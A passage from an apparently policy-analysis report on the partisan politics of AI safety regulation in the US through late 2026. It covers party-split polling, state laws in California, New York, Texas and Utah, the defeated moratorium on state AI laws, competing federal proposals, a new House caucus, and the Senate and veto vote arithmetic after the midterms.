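| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

At least half of Republicans gave the more cautious answer to every question except the last, which also shows why polls can seem to disagree. Wisconsin's researchers counted anyone who thought AI was somewhat, mostly or very risky, and that was nearly everybody. YouGov's figure includes only people who chose the strongest description, and far more of those were Democrats. Intense worry matters in politics because people who feel it are more likely to call a senator or change their vote. The polls were also taken at different times, so some of the gap may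 have opened during the arguments over AI that September.

The near-unanimous poll results are less informative than they look. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that 91 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted safety guardrails. Even if the other 9 percent were all Republicans, most Republicans would still be in favor, provided they made up at least a fifth of the sample. But "guardrails" could mean an incident-reporting form or a ban on superintelligence, so a member of Congress learns little from this number about how to vote on a particular bill.

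Support for a slowdown is the hardest to measure, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it. Politico asked people what they would do at their own imaginary company after seeing an alarming sign, but Wilkins took the result to mean that most people would stop the whole AI buildout. Fox News came closer to the real trade-off in December 2025, when it asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of both parties (Balara, 2025). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose it. But a careful approach could be much milder than a legal pause.

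When AP-NORC asked what the government's priorities for AI should be, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said this of protecting workers. The parties differed little on either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. The parties already disagreed about the environment before AI became a political issue. Data centers' energy use is therefore one of the more partisan arguments an advocate can make for AI rules, while loss of human control is one of the least partisan.

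### Are the gaps growing?

Pollsters word their questions differently, so the best evidence of change comes from repeated questions. Pew Research Center has repeated its question about concern since 2021, and its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares people's confidence in the government and in AI companies in 2024 and 2026. Annenberg asked about regulation and data centers in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. It reinterviewed 93 percent of the original participants, so a change in who took part can't explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

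| Answer | Dates | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 and 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024 and 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 and 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |
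| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Spring and summer 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Spring and summer 2026 | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% |

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Their concern then fell while Democrats' rose, and by June 2025 the two were level. The gap between the parties can therefore be small in a given year even when their voters are moving in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts concern among all adults at 52 percent in June 2026, almost the same as the year before. It breaks the new results down by age, so they don't show whether Democrats have since become the more worried party.

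The largest reversal was in confidence in the government, and it probably has more to do with who was president than with AI. Republicans doubted the government more under Biden, and Democrats doubted it more under Trump. In another Pew survey, from March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36 percent trusted the United States. These answers suggest that many voters would judge the same AI agency differently after a change of president. They don't measure support for rules, because someone who doubts that Trump's officials will regulate AI well may still want a strict law.

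The split over AI companies is newer and harder to dismiss. In 2024, the parties' voters distrusted the companies about equally, but by 2026 they were 12 points apart. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that company reputations in the Axios Harris Poll 100 had shifted similarly, with Democrats' views turning sharply negative while Republicans' improved. The change is consistent with research on party cues, since a Republican president had embraced the industry. But Republicans may also have disliked the companies less once they stopped seeing them as friendly to Democrats.

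Data centers are a counterexample. Trump wants companies to build them quickly, yet opposition to new ones nearby rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats in about four months. Both increases are too large to attribute to chance, unlike the small increases in support for regulation. Trump's opinion may matter less here because people can see and hear a data center and worry about their electricity bill. Few people have comparable experience of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

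Views on the speed of AI development are less settled. In a YouGov (2026) poll from May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July, YouGov found 68 and 56 percent. The gap grew from 5 points to 12, but national polls usually include only a few hundred people from each party, so the change could be chance. AP-NORC's 22-point gap in September may mean that the parties kept drifting apart, or just that a different pollster used different wording. If the drift is real, it would be mostly among Republicans, because the Democratic figures barely changed over the summer.

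### Which party voters trust on AI

Democrats who want their party to own the issue say it already has the lead. Whether polls show this lead depends largely on the choices they offer. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent named the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News (2026)). In September, AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party or both equally. Only 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. About half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI.

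Other polls also suggest that neither party owns the issue of AI. When Pew asked people in July whose AI policies they agreed with, 51 percent said neither party's (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In an NBC News poll from early March, a third of registered voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). In YouGov's September poll, likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI, but most voters don't yet trust Democrats on it.

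Voters divide much more over Trump's handling of AI than over AI itself. *Trump and AI* found that Republicans and Democrats were 7 points apart on whether safety should come before innovation, but 36 points apart on Trump's AI policy, which 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his performance as president overall, but 42 percent had no opinion of his AI policy, and fewer than half thought he put innovation ahead of safety. Many Republican voters seem not to have received a cue from their party on AI yet.

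Republicans' support for AI rules might therefore weaken if they learned where Trump stands. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of Republican respondents his position before asking what rules they want, as Barber and Pope did with the minimum wage.

### How the parties' leaders came apart

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report safety tests, and it also covered discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

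Because the order combined so many subjects, its repeal doesn't prove that Republicans objected to safety tests. Trump's Commerce Department kept the federal institute that tests AI models but removed "safety" from its name. These events fit the worry that advocates lose Republican support when they tie catastrophic risks to other causes, but they also fit the simpler explanation that new presidents repeal their opponents' orders.

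Trump's allies went on to question the motives of people who warned about AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that suited it, which economists call regulatory capture. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests whose cost would ruin a small competitor, so it may profit from strict rules. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can also profit from warning about a real danger, so its motives don't settle whether AI is dangerous.

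The administration's quarrel with Anthropic grew in early 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons rather than loss of control over AI, but it set one of the companies most associated with safety against a Republican president.

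The sharpest public split came in September 2026, and AI companies helped to start it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also called for restraint. Their warnings put Trump in the unusual position of being more enthusiastic about AI than the people selling it. He said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen.

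Sacks, who had by then left the government, answered that companies worried about their speed could slow down on their own. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium. Sacks's argument is a fair challenge to a company that says its own product may be catastrophic. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors, and the danger would remain if the competitors' models were just as risky. Amodei later said he would be open to a verifiable global pause that included China.

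Johnson said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. He objected that Congress might rush into rules it didn't understand. That objection leaves more room for agreement than Trump's remarks did.

Democratic leaders treated the warnings as urgent. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called his members together to discuss what to do, and former president Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. But the Democrats had no agreed policy. Basu thought Trump and the Democrats were so far apart that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029.

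### Disagreement inside each party

Several prominent Republicans did not follow Trump. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis was among the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation.

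These Republicans don't share a single program. Rogers was campaigning in a swing state, where candidates have reason to move toward the middle. DeSantis wants states to keep their power to regulate, which is compatible with weak federal rules. Thune matters most to the argument about polarization, because he is a party leader and was helping to write a safety rule while the president dismissed the danger.

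Democrats disagree mainly about how far to go. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has called for a pause in AI development and wants a joint committee modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee that could force witnesses to testify. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

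Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, described doing nothing or banning AI as "a false choice". In early December, he, fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first congressional caucus specifically about the risks of advanced AI. On policy, Whitesides seems closer to Moran than to Sanders. However, starting a caucus doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and the positions of three members are weak evidence of what the other 432 members of the House think.

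Suspicion of AI companies also crosses party lines. Republican congressman Thomas Massie complained that technology executives write the laws that are supposed to restrain them and then fund politicians through PACs. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it". Massie's complaint is closer to Casar's case against industry money than to Johnson's case for patience.

### What Democratic presidential hopefuls talk about

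Wilkins argued in September that politicians in both parties were too afraid of the industry to use the public's distrust of it. By late October, possible Democratic presidential candidates were at least talking about technology much more. The research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 X posts made between January 1 and October 15, 2026, by 38 accounts linked to 21 possible 2028 candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It also read 3,868 press releases from the same period by the 16 who held office.

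*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X over that period and nearly tripled in the press releases. Technology became the second most common subject of the releases, after jobs and the economy.

Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and has an interest in persuading politicians that the subject wins votes. That isn't a reason to reject the counts, but they measure something broader than AI safety. The technology mentions in the press releases clustered around data centers and banning phones in schools, and a governor can announce a phone ban without taking a position on whether AI could escape human control. The analysis also covered only Democrats. News about AI grew enormously during 2026, and Republicans may have talked about it more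 too, so the increase alone doesn't show that the parties moved apart.

It does show which subjects ambitious Democrats expect their primary voters to care about. A candidate who begins by talking about data centers may later take up catastrophic risk, as Trahan hopes her party will, or may find that data centers alone are enough to win those voters.

### Leaders ahead of their voters

Politicians were at first slower than voters to split along party lines on climate change, whereas on AI a president and his opponents disagreed openly while most of their voters still wanted similar things. The 22-point gap on whether the government has done too little about AI is much smaller than the gap on climate change had become by 2020.

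Voters have split along party lines over Trump's AI policy and whether to trust the government to regulate AI, and they have begun to split over the AI companies, but not over whether AI needs rules. National leaders are divided over whether AI is dangerous enough for the federal government to restrain the industry, but Thune's plan and the new caucus show that requiring companies to test their models and report risks is not yet a partisan position.

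This leaves Republican legislators some room to vote for safety tests, since doing so would put them at odds with Trump but not with most Republican voters. They may have less room during the 2028 campaign if Republican voters react against Democrats' demands for AI rules, as Merkley and Stecula think those voters did on climate change.

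## Whether AI laws have been won without joining a party

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI. California and New York had, and Democrats hold the governorship and large legislative majorities in both states. Advocates who work with both parties did help stop Congress from overriding state laws like these, and stopping it required Republican votes.

### California: a veto, then a smaller law

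State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed SB 1047 in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state. It would also have required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

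The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, so Republicans couldn't have stopped the bill. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it, and he did on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it too. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump at the time, supported it.

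Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn about serious dangers. It doesn't impose a duty of reasonable care or require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

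SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. The Assembly had 20 Republicans, so at least 13 of them did not vote against the bill. But California legislators often skip a vote when they don't want to oppose a bill openly, so it is hard to tell how many Republicans favored it.

### New York: many Republican votes, and a Democratic governor's changes

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

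Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The revised law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The revision also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

The stricter version had passed the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. This is the best evidence from any state that Republicans will vote for a law on catastrophic AI risk. But the bill would have passed without their votes, and supporting it was less politically risky than casting the deciding vote would have been.

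| Bill | Sponsors | Final votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Wiener (Democrat) | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed by a Democrat, 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Wiener (Democrat) | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Signed, 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bores and Gounardes (Democrats) | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | Signed after the governor weakened it, 2025 |

These laws come mainly from Democratic states. Passing them didn't require a cross-party strategy, and such a strategy probably wouldn't have saved SB 1047. But the laws also give advocates little reason to join the Democrats, because it was Democratic governors and members of Congress, along with the industry, who weakened or blocked the bills. Where one party runs a state, advocates still have to persuade that party's politicians.

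### Texas and Utah

Texas, where Republicans control the state government, also passed an AI law in 2025. Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, produce child sexual abuse material or discriminate unlawfully. It passed both chambers almost unanimously. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

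The Texas law is an AI safety law only in a broad sense, because it is about deliberate misuse and would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control. But it gave Texas Republicans something to defend when Congress considered overriding state laws. In Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), Capriglione said he had taken his objections to Senator John Cornyn and Senator Ted Cruz's staff. He also belonged to a multistate group on AI with Democratic legislators from Maryland and Vermont.

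A Utah bill came closer to the California model. In early 2026, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The Republican White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, and the bill didn't pass. Having a Republican sponsor in a Republican state wasn't enough to overcome that opposition.

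### How the moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. It would probably have overridden more than 200 of them, according to an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

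The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue out of budget bills. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for AI and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

This satisfied the Senate parliamentarian but drew new opposition. Opponents warned that states that chose to regulate AI could lose money from the entire $42 billion federal broadband program (Axios, 2025), which gave even governors with no interest in AI a reason to object.

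By the end, the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. They had different reasons, and few of them were mainly worried about human extinction. The attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing consumer protection laws, and some Republicans saw a fight between their states and Silicon Valley. After the vote, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, 2025).

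The most important Republican opponent was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had laws protecting children and musicians from misuse of AI. Two days before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But as Axios explained in a second report (2025), the exemptions didn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocates said Tennessee could lose the protections Blackburn wanted to save because of this loophole.

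Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in trying to remove the moratorium completely. Andrews reported that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The moratorium failed despite powerful support. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had also supported it.

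The margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal collapsed. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted against it, opponents needed only four Republicans to win, and most of the other 49 Republicans probably joined because the result was no longer in doubt. Still, Democrats could not have won without Republican votes. A campaign that treated Republicans as the enemy would have found it harder to win over Blackburn, whose change of mind decided the outcome.

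Leicht pointed out that the winners agreed on little else. To pass a bill that imposes new duties, they would have to agree on what AI companies should be required to do.

### Later attempts to override the states

The White House tried again to block state AI laws in late 2025. Cruz told a reporter that "it is the White House that is driving" the new talks (Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*). Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Republican senators objected that preemption would violate states' rights and that Congress should write national rules before blocking state ones. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House wanted a version that "preserves states' rights" (Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*).

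Republican leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group that supports AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group, whose president is Brad Carson of the Public First network, had an obvious interest in praising its allies, but Thune called the measure controversial.

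Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so this one targeted them indirectly. Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would exempt child safety laws, which might have satisfied Blackburn in July. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later despite the threat.

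In 2026, some supporters of preemption began to offer concessions in exchange for it. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in March that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). In July, Trump met Cruz and Blackburn to discuss a Republican package of AI bills that included the Senate's bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act (Duball, 2026).

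The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House, offers a more direct trade. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the override made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Three years is much shorter than ten, but if Congress failed to agree on stronger rules in that time, the country would have little beyond a federal disclosure law during what many advocates expect to be the most dangerous years.

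### Three federal approaches

By September 2026, people who wanted safeguards could support a narrow bill from leaders of both parties, a ban proposed by the left, or a voluntary agreement with Trump.

| | Testing and reporting bill | Ban on superintelligence | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Trump and AI company leaders |
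| Main duties | Take reasonable precautions and let the government test models | Stop advanced development until a new department writes rules | Run internal safeguards, hire outside auditors, involve boards |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department and federal courts | Up to 20 years in prison | No regulator |
| Position | Talks stalled in September | No Republican sponsor and no vote | Signed September 29 |

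#### The testing and reporting bill

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had already passed an AI law together. Their Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. The House passed it by 409 to 2. The bill had three advantages that a bill on catastrophic risk lacked: identifiable victims, First Lady Melania Trump's support and little opposition from AI companies.

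The new draft, described as a testing and reporting bill, would also have created a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In this respect it resembled the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and sent government auditors to test their models. Negotiators were also discussing a power to block the release of dangerous models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court.

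These terms were plausible because the allies included Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, and Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, disagreements over how far it should go had resurfaced (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

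Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. This provision divided the people who had defeated the moratorium. Cantwell, who wasn't part of the negotiations at that point, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

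On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a wide range of groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups wanted the government to set binding standards with mandatory independent audits, and wanted states to remain free to add their own rules.

Preemption was a large part of what the bill offered Republicans and the industry, and it was also a main reason for advocates to oppose the bill. Advocates can't resolve that conflict by acting neutral. They would have to decide how strict a federal law must be before it is worth losing California's and New York's laws. The draft's duty of care goes further than anything in SB 53, so the trade might have been a good one, depending on how the bill defined "reasonable", which Reuters could not find out.

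Republicans weren't united either. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told reporters he didn't see a solution ready for a vote. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Anthropic, the industry's friendliest company, may also have been an obstacle. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. In October, Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

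Even a finished bill would have needed Trump's support, and he had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules because existing powers were enough. One person Semafor quoted thought a deal could pass if Trump endorsed it and silenced critics on the populist right such as Steve Bannon.

#### The ban

Sanders and Casar didn't have to bargain with Cruz, so they could propose what they wanted without giving up state laws. Their bill gave anyone who fears superintelligence a clear position to support and got the attention of possible presidential candidates, but no Republican sponsored it.

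It didn't have the whole Democratic Party's support either. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan, whose bill has a Republican partner, as an example of his party's work on AI.

A bill that can't pass may still help others pass by making them look moderate. Representative George Whitesides, for example, presents his own proposals as an alternative to both inaction and a ban. But proposing a ban could convince Republicans that any safety bill is a first step toward shutting the industry down. There isn't much evidence yet for either effect.

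#### The accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took effect without Congress. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the text. Companies agreed to run their own safeguards, bring in external auditors and involve their boards in oversight. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had until December 31 to hire auditors.

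This choice of allies produced a result that the Senate talks hadn't. A president who had called AI takeover a hoax put his name to outside audits of AI companies, so he seems to object more to legal duties than to safeguards in general. The drawback was that one of the companies that had tried hardest to stop states from regulating AI helped write its own obligations. The accord created no regulator but left room for later legislation.

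Two weeks before the signing, the groups that wrote to Senate leaders warned that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Auditors' findings could still help Congress write a better law. But a company can stop cooperating if auditors find something that would be expensive for it, and the next president can drop the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's executive order.

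### Who joined the new caucus

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, announced on November 19, 2026, has 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans, made up of its three founders and 26 other members listed in Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called the number of Republicans notable, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah, where the White House had opposed Fiefia's bill earlier that year.

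The caucus's members don't agree on much beyond the importance of the subject. They include Casar and Obernolte, who would override state laws. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, three of the California Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, are also members. Those three may now take catastrophic risk more seriously, or they may always have taken it seriously but disliked that particular bill.

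The caucus plans to write legislation and endorse existing bipartisan bills, which seems to exclude the Sanders–Casar ban unless it attracts a Republican. A likely candidate for endorsement is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Rep. George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, both caucus members. The bill would track how well the most advanced AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

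The caucus also wants to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members soon after an AI incident. These briefings could matter as much as its endorsements. If members of both parties first hear an incident explained at the same briefing, they have a little time to learn the facts before their leaders tell them whom to blame.

### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the Senate result. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 54 Senate seats, or 56 with the two independents who sit with them, and Republicans will hold 44. In the House, Democrats will have 260 to 262 seats and Republicans 173 to 175, depending on a few results that were still unsettled on December 5.

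The table shows how many Republican votes a Democratic bill would need if every seat is filled, everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic side | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

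Democrats would now need four Republicans to end debate, which is much more realistic than the 13 they would have needed with 47 seats in the previous Senate. Thune, Cruz and Josh Hawley have worked on bills to test advanced AI, so if those three accepted the terms, Democrats would need only one more. But Thune and Cruz would probably ask for limits on state laws, and Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, might refuse.

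The number of Republican votes needed also depends on which bill Democrats choose. Supporters would need only four Republicans to end debate on a modest reporting law that every Democrat backed, but they would need 14 for a ban on superintelligence if ten Democratic senators voted against it. Even after electing more Democrats, supporters would therefore still need a bill that the party's moderates can accept.

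A veto is much harder to overcome. An override would need votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans (11) and about a sixth of House Republicans (28 to 30). Even if all eight Republicans in the caucus return in January and vote to override, supporters would have to find at least 20 others. Every Republican who voted to override would be openly defying Trump, which is a bigger step than joining a caucus.

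Democrats could make a veto riskier by attaching safety rules to the annual defense bill, which is how the Corporate Transparency Act became law over Trump's veto. Republicans who support the military might vote for the package even if they wouldn't defy Trump over AI alone. The White House tried and failed to get preemption into the defense bill in 2025, but a Democratic majority will have more control over what goes in.

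Trump could also sign a bill. He would have more reason to if it gave companies one national standard, or if he could present it as completing his own accord. He would be less likely to listen to advocates who had spent the previous year campaigning against him, so somebody like Moran might have to suggest this.

### If one party wins everything in 2028

If Democrats win the presidency in 2028 and keep both chambers, Trump's veto would end in January 2029, but the Senate's 60-vote rule would remain. With 56 seats, Democrats would still need four Republican votes. They would need none if they gained four seats, or if a simple majority of senators voted to end the rule for legislation. Democrats ended it for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

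An advocate who expects Democrats to end the Senate's 60-vote rule has a stronger reason to join them, since the party could then pass a strict law alone. But the rule also protects laws once they pass. Without it, a later Republican government could repeal the strict law and override every state AI law with a bare majority.

Suppose a safety law somehow survives Trump, and Republicans then win the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2028. If the filibuster is still in place and they have 52 Senate seats, they would need eight Democrats to repeal the law or pass a moratorium on state safety laws. But they could weaken the law without Democratic votes. A budget bill could cut the money for the government's auditors. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature can cancel regulations that an agency finished in the last months of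 the previous administration. The new president could also appoint officials who don't enforce the law.

Advocates can limit some of this damage when they write the bill. Duties set out in the law itself are harder to remove than duties an agency adds later by regulation. The bill could also let states enforce the federal standard, so that enforcement could continue if the federal government stopped. Detailed duties go out of date faster, though, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months.

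Republicans could also end the 60-vote rule themselves, whatever Democrats do in 2029. Trump urged them to in 2025, and Thune refused.

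## What backing candidates of both parties achieved in 2026

Advocates who need votes from both parties can try to persuade current members of Congress or help elect friendlier ones. In 2026, AI safety groups tried the second approach on a large scale for the first time. The Democrats they backed won in November, but most of the Republicans they backed lost. Republicans of every kind did terribly that year, so the results are weak evidence of whether the money helped.

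The closest precedent, from 2022, was discouraging. Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy and pandemics but never held office, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. A super PAC financed by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help him, an unusually large sum for a House primary. Rival candidates attacked the spending as a billionaire's attempt to buy the seat. Flynn got about 18 percent of the vote and lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about 37 percent. He might have done even worse without the money, since few voters had heard of him, but the spending became one of the main things they learned about him.

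### Two networks and their advertisements

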